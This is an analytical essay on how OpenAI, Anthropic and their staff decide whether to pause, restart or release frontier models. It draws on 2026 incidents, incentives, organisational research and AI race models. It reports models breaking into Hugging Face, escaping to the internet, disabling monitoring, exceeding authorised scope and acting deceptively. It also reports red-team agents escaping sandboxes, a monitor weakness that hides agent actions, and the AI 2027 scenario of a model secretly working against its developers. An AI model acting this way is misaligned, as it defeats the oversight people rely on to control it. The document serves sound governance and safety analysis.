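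On launch day, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His belief did not trigger any step in the framework, which has no threshold for AGI. OpenAI tightened its rules because of Astra's hacking ability and the July break-in. A model with the same general ability but weaker hacking skills might have received much less scrutiny.

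### The dispute over an earlier red line

Some outside experts thought OpenAI should have applied its Critical rule in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted three of them two weeks before the Astra announcement. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, noted that it had worked alone over a weekend, trying different lines of attack and combining several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

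A model can reach the threshold by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" or, when given only a general goal, by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets. Johnson conceded that the rule on unknown flaws might require deeper flaws than the July models used, such as ones that give control of an operating system. The experts' case is stronger under the rule on new kinds of attack, which doesn't mention severity. But OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not well defended or that the attack was not new, because the framework defines neither term.

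OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. On 7 August it said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, so it never gave the unreleased model that rating. OpenAI has said the safeguards it applied to released models would probably have prevented the break-in. That does not settle the dispute, because OpenAI measures a model's ability with its refusals largely removed.

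The evidence on Astra was broader than a single attack, which may justify the different ratings. But the July attack was real, while most of the evidence on Astra came from controlled tests. If OpenAI had rated the unreleased model Critical in July, the instruction to halt would have applied before the company had suitable safeguards, which is the situation the rule was written for. OpenAI did deactivate that model and pause much of its other work, so a Critical rating may have made little difference. But OpenAI took these steps by choice and could set its own conditions for restarting.

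OpenAI had already read its rules narrowly once that year. In February, critics said it had skipped required protections against misbehaviour for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking. The company replied that these protections applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. Johnson argued that this excuse did not apply to the July models, which reportedly worked for days.

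### The September pause

OpenAI stopped work again after a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This was broader than the earlier two-week pause, which had covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause began on 20 September, the day of the incident.

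The public learned of the training pause on about 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI later said it had paused because the research model escaped, and the dates support this, since the pause began about five days before the disclosure. But Condon's report for the Associated Press connected the pause with the disclosure, so many readers probably thought OpenAI had stopped training because of the government websites.

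OpenAI took a week to discover the July break-in, but in September it stopped the work on the day of the incident. Its new monitoring probably helped. The first round of repairs was still inadequate, because the model got out 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new security requirements.

OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed these problems. It then reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule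 out routes that are harder to exploit.

Nobody outside OpenAI confirmed that it had met its own condition for restarting. The company disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Until then, rivals and governments that relied on its last public statement would have believed that its strongest models were still on hold. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

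### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, a decision separate from the pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting with hard tasks than earlier models, which tended to give up. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it fell short on two standards, staying within its authorised scope and telling users clearly what it had done. It sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal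 report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Jain described a trade-off between these goals. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are there because someone wants it to stop.

None of these faults is a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI held the model back on standards it applied by choice. The timing was convenient, because Brockman signed the White House Accord the next day. But Altman was also due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference that day, where a new flagship model would have been welcome, so it is hard to see the decision as free publicity. The loss was limited, because OpenAI still released two other models in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, according to its *Safety* news page.

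News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model. In mid-November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards, which fits a delay better than a cancellation. OpenAI said its new requirements slow its releases but make it more confident about moving forward.

### Who decided, and what the board did

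The public record shows little about how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its leaders and the board's Safety and Security Committee shared responsibility for these decisions. OpenAI's four posts on Astra between 7 August and 3 September use "we" throughout and mention neither the group nor the committee. Altman, Glaese, Jain and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the decisions publicly, but that does not establish who made them.

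OpenAI has mentioned the committee's role twice. In July a spokesperson told Fortune that it was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This is a general procedure, and the wording makes the advisory group's review optional. Neither statement shows that directors ordered, approved or opposed any of the pauses, the Critical designation or the release. The committee can block a release, but there is no public sign that it considered blocking Astra's.

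OpenAI has assigned responsibility most clearly for the smallest decision, pausing a suspicious job, which named teams must do under the 30-minute rule. Leaders need less supervision when they stop work than when they restart it, since a mistaken pause mainly delays work. The restart on 28 August, the release on 3 September and the second restart on 1 October most needed an independent check. OpenAI has published its reasons for all three decisions but hasn't said who approved them.

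## What pressures inside the company act on the decision?

Whoever approved OpenAI's restarts and Astra's release considered more than the safety evidence. Anthropic admits in its Responsible Scaling Policy that safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Outsiders can see these pressures most clearly at Anthropic, which had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

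### Money

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 by selling shares at $83 each. By the end of the first day, its employees' options and other equity were worth more than $270 billion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* relays an outside estimate that about 96% of the company's 5,300 staff hold more than $1 million each, and about 600 hold more than $100 million.

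Most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Staff other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day. An employee with $10 million in shares who sold the maximum would have $9 million left, and would lose $2.7 million if news of a halt in training cut the price by 30%. Employees who plan to give shares to charity have a stake in the price too. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that long-serving staff can pledge up to half their vested shares, and that the company will match the gift three to one.

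The founders could accept a fall in the share price more easily than most of their staff could, because each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at the final price. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a founder can also sell or give away 98% of their stock before losing a say in how the founders' controlling share votes.

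Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, so it would need higher sales or money from investors to cover these bills and its other costs. If payments were spread evenly, about $8 billion would come due during a six-week pause.

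A short pause wouldn't necessarily ruin the company. The chips could still serve customers or run safety research while training stopped. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, nearly twice the year's commitments.

Delaying a release would soon hurt a company's revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If Anthropic withheld new models for six months while rivals kept releasing theirs, it would be selling only models at least six months old, which brought in less than a fifth of its revenue that quarter.

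Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. But Financial Express reports that it also told them its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, shareholders invested to get a breakthrough in automated research, and leaders who stopped to examine one would be interrupting the plan they had just presented to investors.

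Amodei publicly called for slower progress two months before the sale, so the approaching listing did not stop him from arguing for caution. He has also reportedly worried that AI workers put money before mission. Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). The question may discourage people who come only for the money, but employees still have a financial interest in the company once they hold shares.

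### Information and secrecy

Few people would know about a breakthrough at first, and leaders would have good reasons to keep it that way. A new training method or model design could be worth billions to a rival, and some details might help others build something dangerous. Spying is also a real threat. Police arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's sensitive meetings weeks before the company dismissed three researchers in October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

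But a small circle has fewer people who might spot a mistake, and its members may be the ones who built the model. To limit this problem, Anthropic has promised to share its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, or about 4% of its staff, and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance. That helps once the company has assessed a model, but it may not help during the first week after a jump in capability, when no report exists.

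Secrecy also limits outside reviewers. OpenAI let METR investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, but its head of safety research, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A letter to OpenAI published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company dictated the terms and released data on only one week of the operation. In October Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but said its employees should not tell them about model architectures. If a new architecture caused a jump in capability, the reviewers could study the resulting model without learning what caused the jump.

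There is less public evidence on whether staff soften bad news before it reaches the top. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, insiders adjust their message to the audience. That doesn't show that they mislead their own chief executive, though it would be dangerous if they did.

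### Time

The companies decided quickly in 2026. Anthropic gave its reviewers 24 hours with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after reaching it. Nobody has published how long the people involved had been awake. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, said part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a rollercoaster summer", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. His remark was a bitter aside from someone with a grievance, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's leaders.

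Tired people who can't settle a question tend to accept the default. Under an ordinary launch schedule, that means launching, but OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts makes a pause the default. A company can reduce the harm from exhaustion by deciding in advance what happens when nobody is sure, and by waiting until people have slept to decide whether to restart.

### The belief that the right people should get there first

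Coxon worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, but for different reasons. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to build it themselves because "no one else will act responsibly", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

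Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, largely agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. So Anthropic's leaders can take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still approve the next model.

Their reasoning depends on three claims: that someone will soon build such a system, that the others would be less careful, and that Anthropic will stay careful under pressure. A sudden breakthrough would be strong evidence for the first claim but would provide almost no evidence about the other two. The breakthrough might therefore make leaders more determined to continue, even as it alarmed everyone else.

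The belief can also support restraint, since founders who fear a catastrophe have more reason to stop. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. But he feared that under more pressure people would "skip steps in the oversight process". He left two months before his first shares would have vested, so he had no financial stake in the company, but his account is based on a short time there.

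### What organisational research suggests

Researchers have studied for decades how organisations decide under pressure, though none of the classic work involved AI companies. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed earlier studies, without collecting new data, and argued that people, groups and organisations respond to threats in similar ways. They take in less information, power moves to fewer people higher up, and they fall back on what they already do well.

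At an AI company, the familiar response would be to train and ship the next model. OpenAI's behaviour after the July break-in only partly fits the theory. The company limited METR's inquiry and later searched for leakers, but it also paused some training, changed how it monitored its models and invited outsiders to test that monitoring.

The comparison is weakest for the breakthrough itself. The theory defines a threat as an external event that people expect to harm their vital interests (Amabile and Conti, 1999), but a breakthrough would be mostly good news for the company that made it. *Managerial autism* (Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) studied a closer case, Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010, and found that their internal stress was often positive. Even for ordinary threats, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and Mazzei, 2025) concluded from a literature review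 that researchers still need to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

Experiments on "escalating commitment" test whether people invest more in a choice after it goes wrong. In 1976 Barry Staw had 240 business students play a manager allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division received the first $10 million, and others learned that a previous manager had chosen. After hearing how that division had performed, each student split another $20 million between the two.

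| Average share of the $20 million given to the first division | It had done badly | It had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $8.9 million | $8.4 million |

Students gave the most money to a failing division when they had picked it themselves. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $10 million on a plane and finished 90% of it when a competitor began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last of the research money to finish the plane. When the company had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 said they would spend the same sum on the same plane.

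Anthropic's computing contracts could have a similar effect. Payments the company owes whether or not it keeps training are not a reason to continue, but leaders may feel that stopping would waste the money. Needing revenue to make those payments is a better reason.

The experiments also differ from a breakthrough in that escalation appeared after failure, and a breakthrough is a success. A closer match would be a case where the model works very well but the safeguards its leaders approved fail. The students were allocating imaginary money and had no lawyers, auditors or colleagues to answer to. Still, Staw's result is a reason for a company to let someone who did not approve a training run decide whether to restart it.

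The Challenger disaster followed a real decision by experienced professionals. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). They feared that rubber rings would not seal the boosters' joints in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The next morning, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objections, and that some key managers had slept very little.

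The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the decision from official records and interviews in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). For years, O-rings had come back damaged from flights that ended safely, and each time engineers and managers had widened their idea of acceptable damage. Vaughan called this process, in which nobody had to do anything their colleagues considered wrong, the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

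AI companies are accumulating similar near misses, and each one that ends harmlessly can make the next seem normal. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview and kept using it. The Hans India reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases of models disabling monitoring systems while they worked.

The cases differ in important ways, though. NASA saw the same part fail in the same way, but a new model can fail in ways no earlier one did, so a safe record is weaker evidence that it is safe. OpenAI also responded to its incidents by stopping work and tightening its rules, rather than getting used to them. Vaughan described a gradual drift over several years. A sudden jump would be harder to overlook, so her account may apply better to a breakthrough that arrives through several slightly better models.

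Organisations can resist some of these tendencies. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends borrowing from crew resource management, which trains airline captains to listen and junior crew to speak up, and from organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. The paper supports its recommendations with theory and earlier findings but doesn't test them on an AI company. These remedies would work only if staff could disagree safely.

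### Ways to object

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its safety policy, and they can choose to report to an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's team. The company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also says non-disparagement clauses will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist.

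These channels are for reporting breaches of the policy. After a breakthrough, Anthropic's leaders could probably continue training without a breach, because the policy requires delay only in narrow circumstances. An employee who thought the decision was reckless could object but might have no violation to report.

OpenAI's record is more troubled. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the next month more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They also asked for protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes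 fail.

California's SB 53 protects safety staff who go to the authorities, but not those who go only to a nonprofit auditor such as METR.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

That gap mattered in October 2026. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had also campaigned for models whose written reasoning people can read. In August Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build designs that hide that reasoning, and he says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

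On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. They described the reasons they had heard in public posts and in interviews with The Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times carried.

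| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with an outside party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are good security practice |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, and opened one sensitive message by mistake |

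OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. The company told Fortune there was a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It said the researchers' use of Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason for the firings. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

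The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages destroy the records that could have cleared the researchers. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private. But OpenAI has asked people to trust a finding it won't describe, about employees who had pressed it on safety. Korbak says the company put nothing in writing. In April 2024 OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers, and had earlier taken security concerns to the board.

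The firings' effect on other staff depends less on OpenAI's motives than on what those staff conclude from them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it. In their letter to the board and OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, considers those rules a key early test of whether OpenAI means its promises of openness.

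### Whether staff push for caution or for continuing

The strongest staff action so far, the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return to OpenAI, favoured keeping the company going. It was about who should run the company, but it showed that staff can defeat a board within days when they agree. Anthropic's employees also have formal power, through a class of shares that gives them votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees who tried to restrain a popular chief executive would have to contend with employees whose savings depend on the share price.

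Staff have also organised for caution, but mainly for measures that would apply to every company. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* points out that the statement did not call for a pause. Amodei and Pachocki also signed, so employees took little risk by signing. Wang later guessed that the signatories, by then nearly 1,400, made up 8–10% of frontier companies' staff. Others may have agreed without signing, but the number is not evidence that most staff would demand that their own employer stop alone.

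Short pauses seem to meet little resistance from staff. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days in September, and there is no public sign that its employees rebelled. A pause of several months would test their loyalty much more, especially if the share price fell and a competitor offered them jobs.

Individual employees push for caution more effectively, by finding problems and telling leaders about them, as Anthropic's security researchers did with Mythos Preview. Companies lose some of these people over time. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI in 2024, and two of its senior safety leaders left later that year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A resignation can draw attention, as Coxon's did, but it leaves the company with one fewer sceptic when the next surprising result comes in.

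## Would leaders race if they feared a rival was close?

A close rival would be an obvious source of the pressure that worried Coxon. No company has yet faced such a rival with AGI at stake, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, paid experiments, role-playing games and companies' reactions to rivals' ordinary launches.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model works like this:

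- Each team has a skill, a number picked at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing one.
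- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill, µ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that abandons all its precautions makes up only a tenth of the largest possible gap in skill. If µ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by being slightly more reckless.

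Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other. In the formulas, n is the number of teams, and a result above 1 means total safety.

| What the teams know | Safety level they choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's skill, including their own | µ ÷ (e × n) |
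| Only their own skill, x | x ÷ (e × n − e + 1) |
| Everyone's skill | The winner chooses its lead over the second team ÷ e |

Every formula reflects the same tradeoff. A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, and the greater its enmity, the more it cares about winning. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds danger.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and e is 1. If neither team knows anything about skill, both choose total safety. A team that cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, adding about 0.05 to its expected payoff. But it would also have a 10% chance of causing a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which would subtract 0.05 and leave it no better off.

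Suppose team A has a skill of 1.5 and team B has a skill of 1.2. If each knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level of half that number, so A chooses 0.75 and wins with a 25% chance of disaster. If each knows both skills, A lowers its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. A goes that low because at any higher level B could win by dropping nearly all its precautions, and B would prefer even a small chance of its own success to letting A win.

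| What the teams know | Close race (skills 1.5 and 1.2) | Wide lead (skills 1.8 and 0.4) | Average over all possible skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own skill | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 70% | 0% | 42% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. In this example, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous on average. A team that knows nothing has to choose a safety level that suits the average case, but a team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to take much greater risks. If A knows it has a wide lead, it can choose total safety without losing the race. The model therefore predicts that leaders who made a breakthrough would be careful if they knew they were far ahead and reckless if they knew a rival was close.

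### What changes the result

Adding competitors makes disaster much more likely in the example. With five teams, the average chance of disaster is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% in both other cases. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. They also found that adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

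Less enmity lowers the chance of disaster in every case. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example, the average chance of disaster falls from 33% to 19% when each team knows only its own skill, and from 42% to 23% when each knows both teams' skill.

The model gives some support to McCandlish's defence of the redactions in METR's report, since details of Anthropic's progress could push a rival to take more risks. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that reduces enmity. Even apart from its effect on trust, openness can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams, and with e and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if each team knows both teams' skill, and 78% if each knows only its own.

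The model also assumes that teams have correct information. If A had the wide lead but wrongly believed that B's skill was 1.7, it would choose a safety level of 0.1 and run a 90% risk of disaster to beat a team that was far behind. Leaders who overestimate a rival can therefore take as much risk as leaders whose rival really is close.

Leaders who think a rival is careless have a reason to win even if they bear it no ill will. Suppose a company believes the outcome has a 90% chance of being good if it wins and a 50% chance if its rival does, and it does not mind who succeeds. It would cut some precautions if that made winning much more likely, but it would gain nothing by cutting them below the rival's level. OpenAI's competitor clause similarly requires it to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it is responding to.

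Real leaders have options that the model leaves out. Its teams choose a safety level once and cannot pause, make agreements or change course when they learn something new. No board or government can stop them, and they all agree on how dangerous each cut to safety would be. The model shows how a race could make careful people act recklessly, but its percentages are not estimates for real companies.

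### The distance to the finish

A later paper, *To regulate or not: a social dynamics analysis of the race for AI supremacy* (2019), added time to the race by requiring teams to complete a number of development steps before they reach the goal. Careful teams pay an extra cost in each round and move more slowly than careless ones.

A careful leader can still win if it is far enough ahead. Suppose a careful team moves one step per round and a careless team moves 1.5. A careless rival with 12 steps to go needs eight rounds, so a careful leader must have fewer than eight steps left, which means a lead of more than four. If the rival has only three steps to go, a lead of just over one step is enough. With the same lead, a company that had almost reached AGI could therefore be more cautious than one with years of work ahead.

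That holds only if the race ends when a company reaches AGI. If each model helps build the next, leaders may see a breakthrough as the start of a faster race, in which a small lead could grow or disappear.

Some analysts instead compare the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. In December 2025 RAND described a study that found the United States and China could face such a dilemma over AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is always the better choice. It argues that racing increases several risks for the racer too, that the gains may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

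### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It paired 338 people, recruited online, as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied.

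A winner who had made only unsafe choices had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their points, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had made unsafe choices half the time faced half that risk.

Players had a strong incentive to make one unsafe choice, even in the most dangerous version. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safety would get 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would win the whole prize but run a 10% risk of losing it, averaging about 99 points, while the other would get fewer than nine.

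Players often chose unsafe development in all three versions. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that both would matter.

A player's choices depended much more on the opponent. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. Players who were behind were also more likely to take risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

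These findings partly contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader lowers its safety level to stay ahead of a close rival. In the experiment, leading made people somewhat more careful. If companies behave the same way, a sudden breakthrough might make the company that achieved it more cautious and its competitors more reckless, particularly if they saw that company cutting corners.

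The evidence is suggestive at best. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the results do not show cause and effect. The players were members of the public risking only their own points, whereas a company might be risking other people's lives and has staff, lawyers and a reputation to think about. Every player could see the opponent's choices and progress, so the experiment did not test whether secrecy makes a race safer.

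### Intelligence Rising

People can also act out an AI race in a tabletop exercise, where they play decision-makers in an invented crisis. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide the results of their choices.

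The company teams almost always raced. Teams often made agreements with each other but commonly broke them. In the facilitators' experience, no team delayed deploying an AI system because of safety concerns.

Real companies have already been more cautious than that. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Neither company believed it was giving up AGI, but given these delays, the game may understate how much restraint leaders would show.

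The game's designers also ran it and wrote up its lessons, so their expectations may have influenced the rules, the players and the conclusions. The 43 sessions shared the same rules and are not a random sample of real crises. If something never happened in them, we therefore can't infer that its true frequency is probably below about 7%, as we could from 43 independent trials.

### The AI Futures Project's exercises

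The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of governments, leading AI companies, safety researchers and AI systems. The person playing the AI gets its goals at random, so the AI may support the humans, work against them, or do some of both.

One player compared two versions of the game. In one, the US government was much more worried and competent than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was worried and competent, while the AI companies behaved as players expected them to. The AIs won easily, and the player noted that China had much less leverage than the United States.

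Two games are a small sample, and the organisers decided in advance which government would be cautious. The players running companies were also acting out their own beliefs about how companies behave, so if they all expected companies to race, the companies in the game would race, even if real leaders might not. The comparison is more useful for showing that a government with power over the leading companies could change the result.

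### A fictional vote on whether to slow down

The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, with help from earlier tabletop exercises. In it, a fictional US company called OpenBrain uses a model named Agent-4 to do most of its research. Staff find inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is secretly working against them, while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model or restrict it and investigate.

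The story has two endings, each resulting from a narrow committee vote. If the committee votes to race, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain investigates, proves that Agent-4 has deceived it, shuts the model down and builds safer ones. In this ending, the US government keeps the country ahead by pooling other American companies' computing power.

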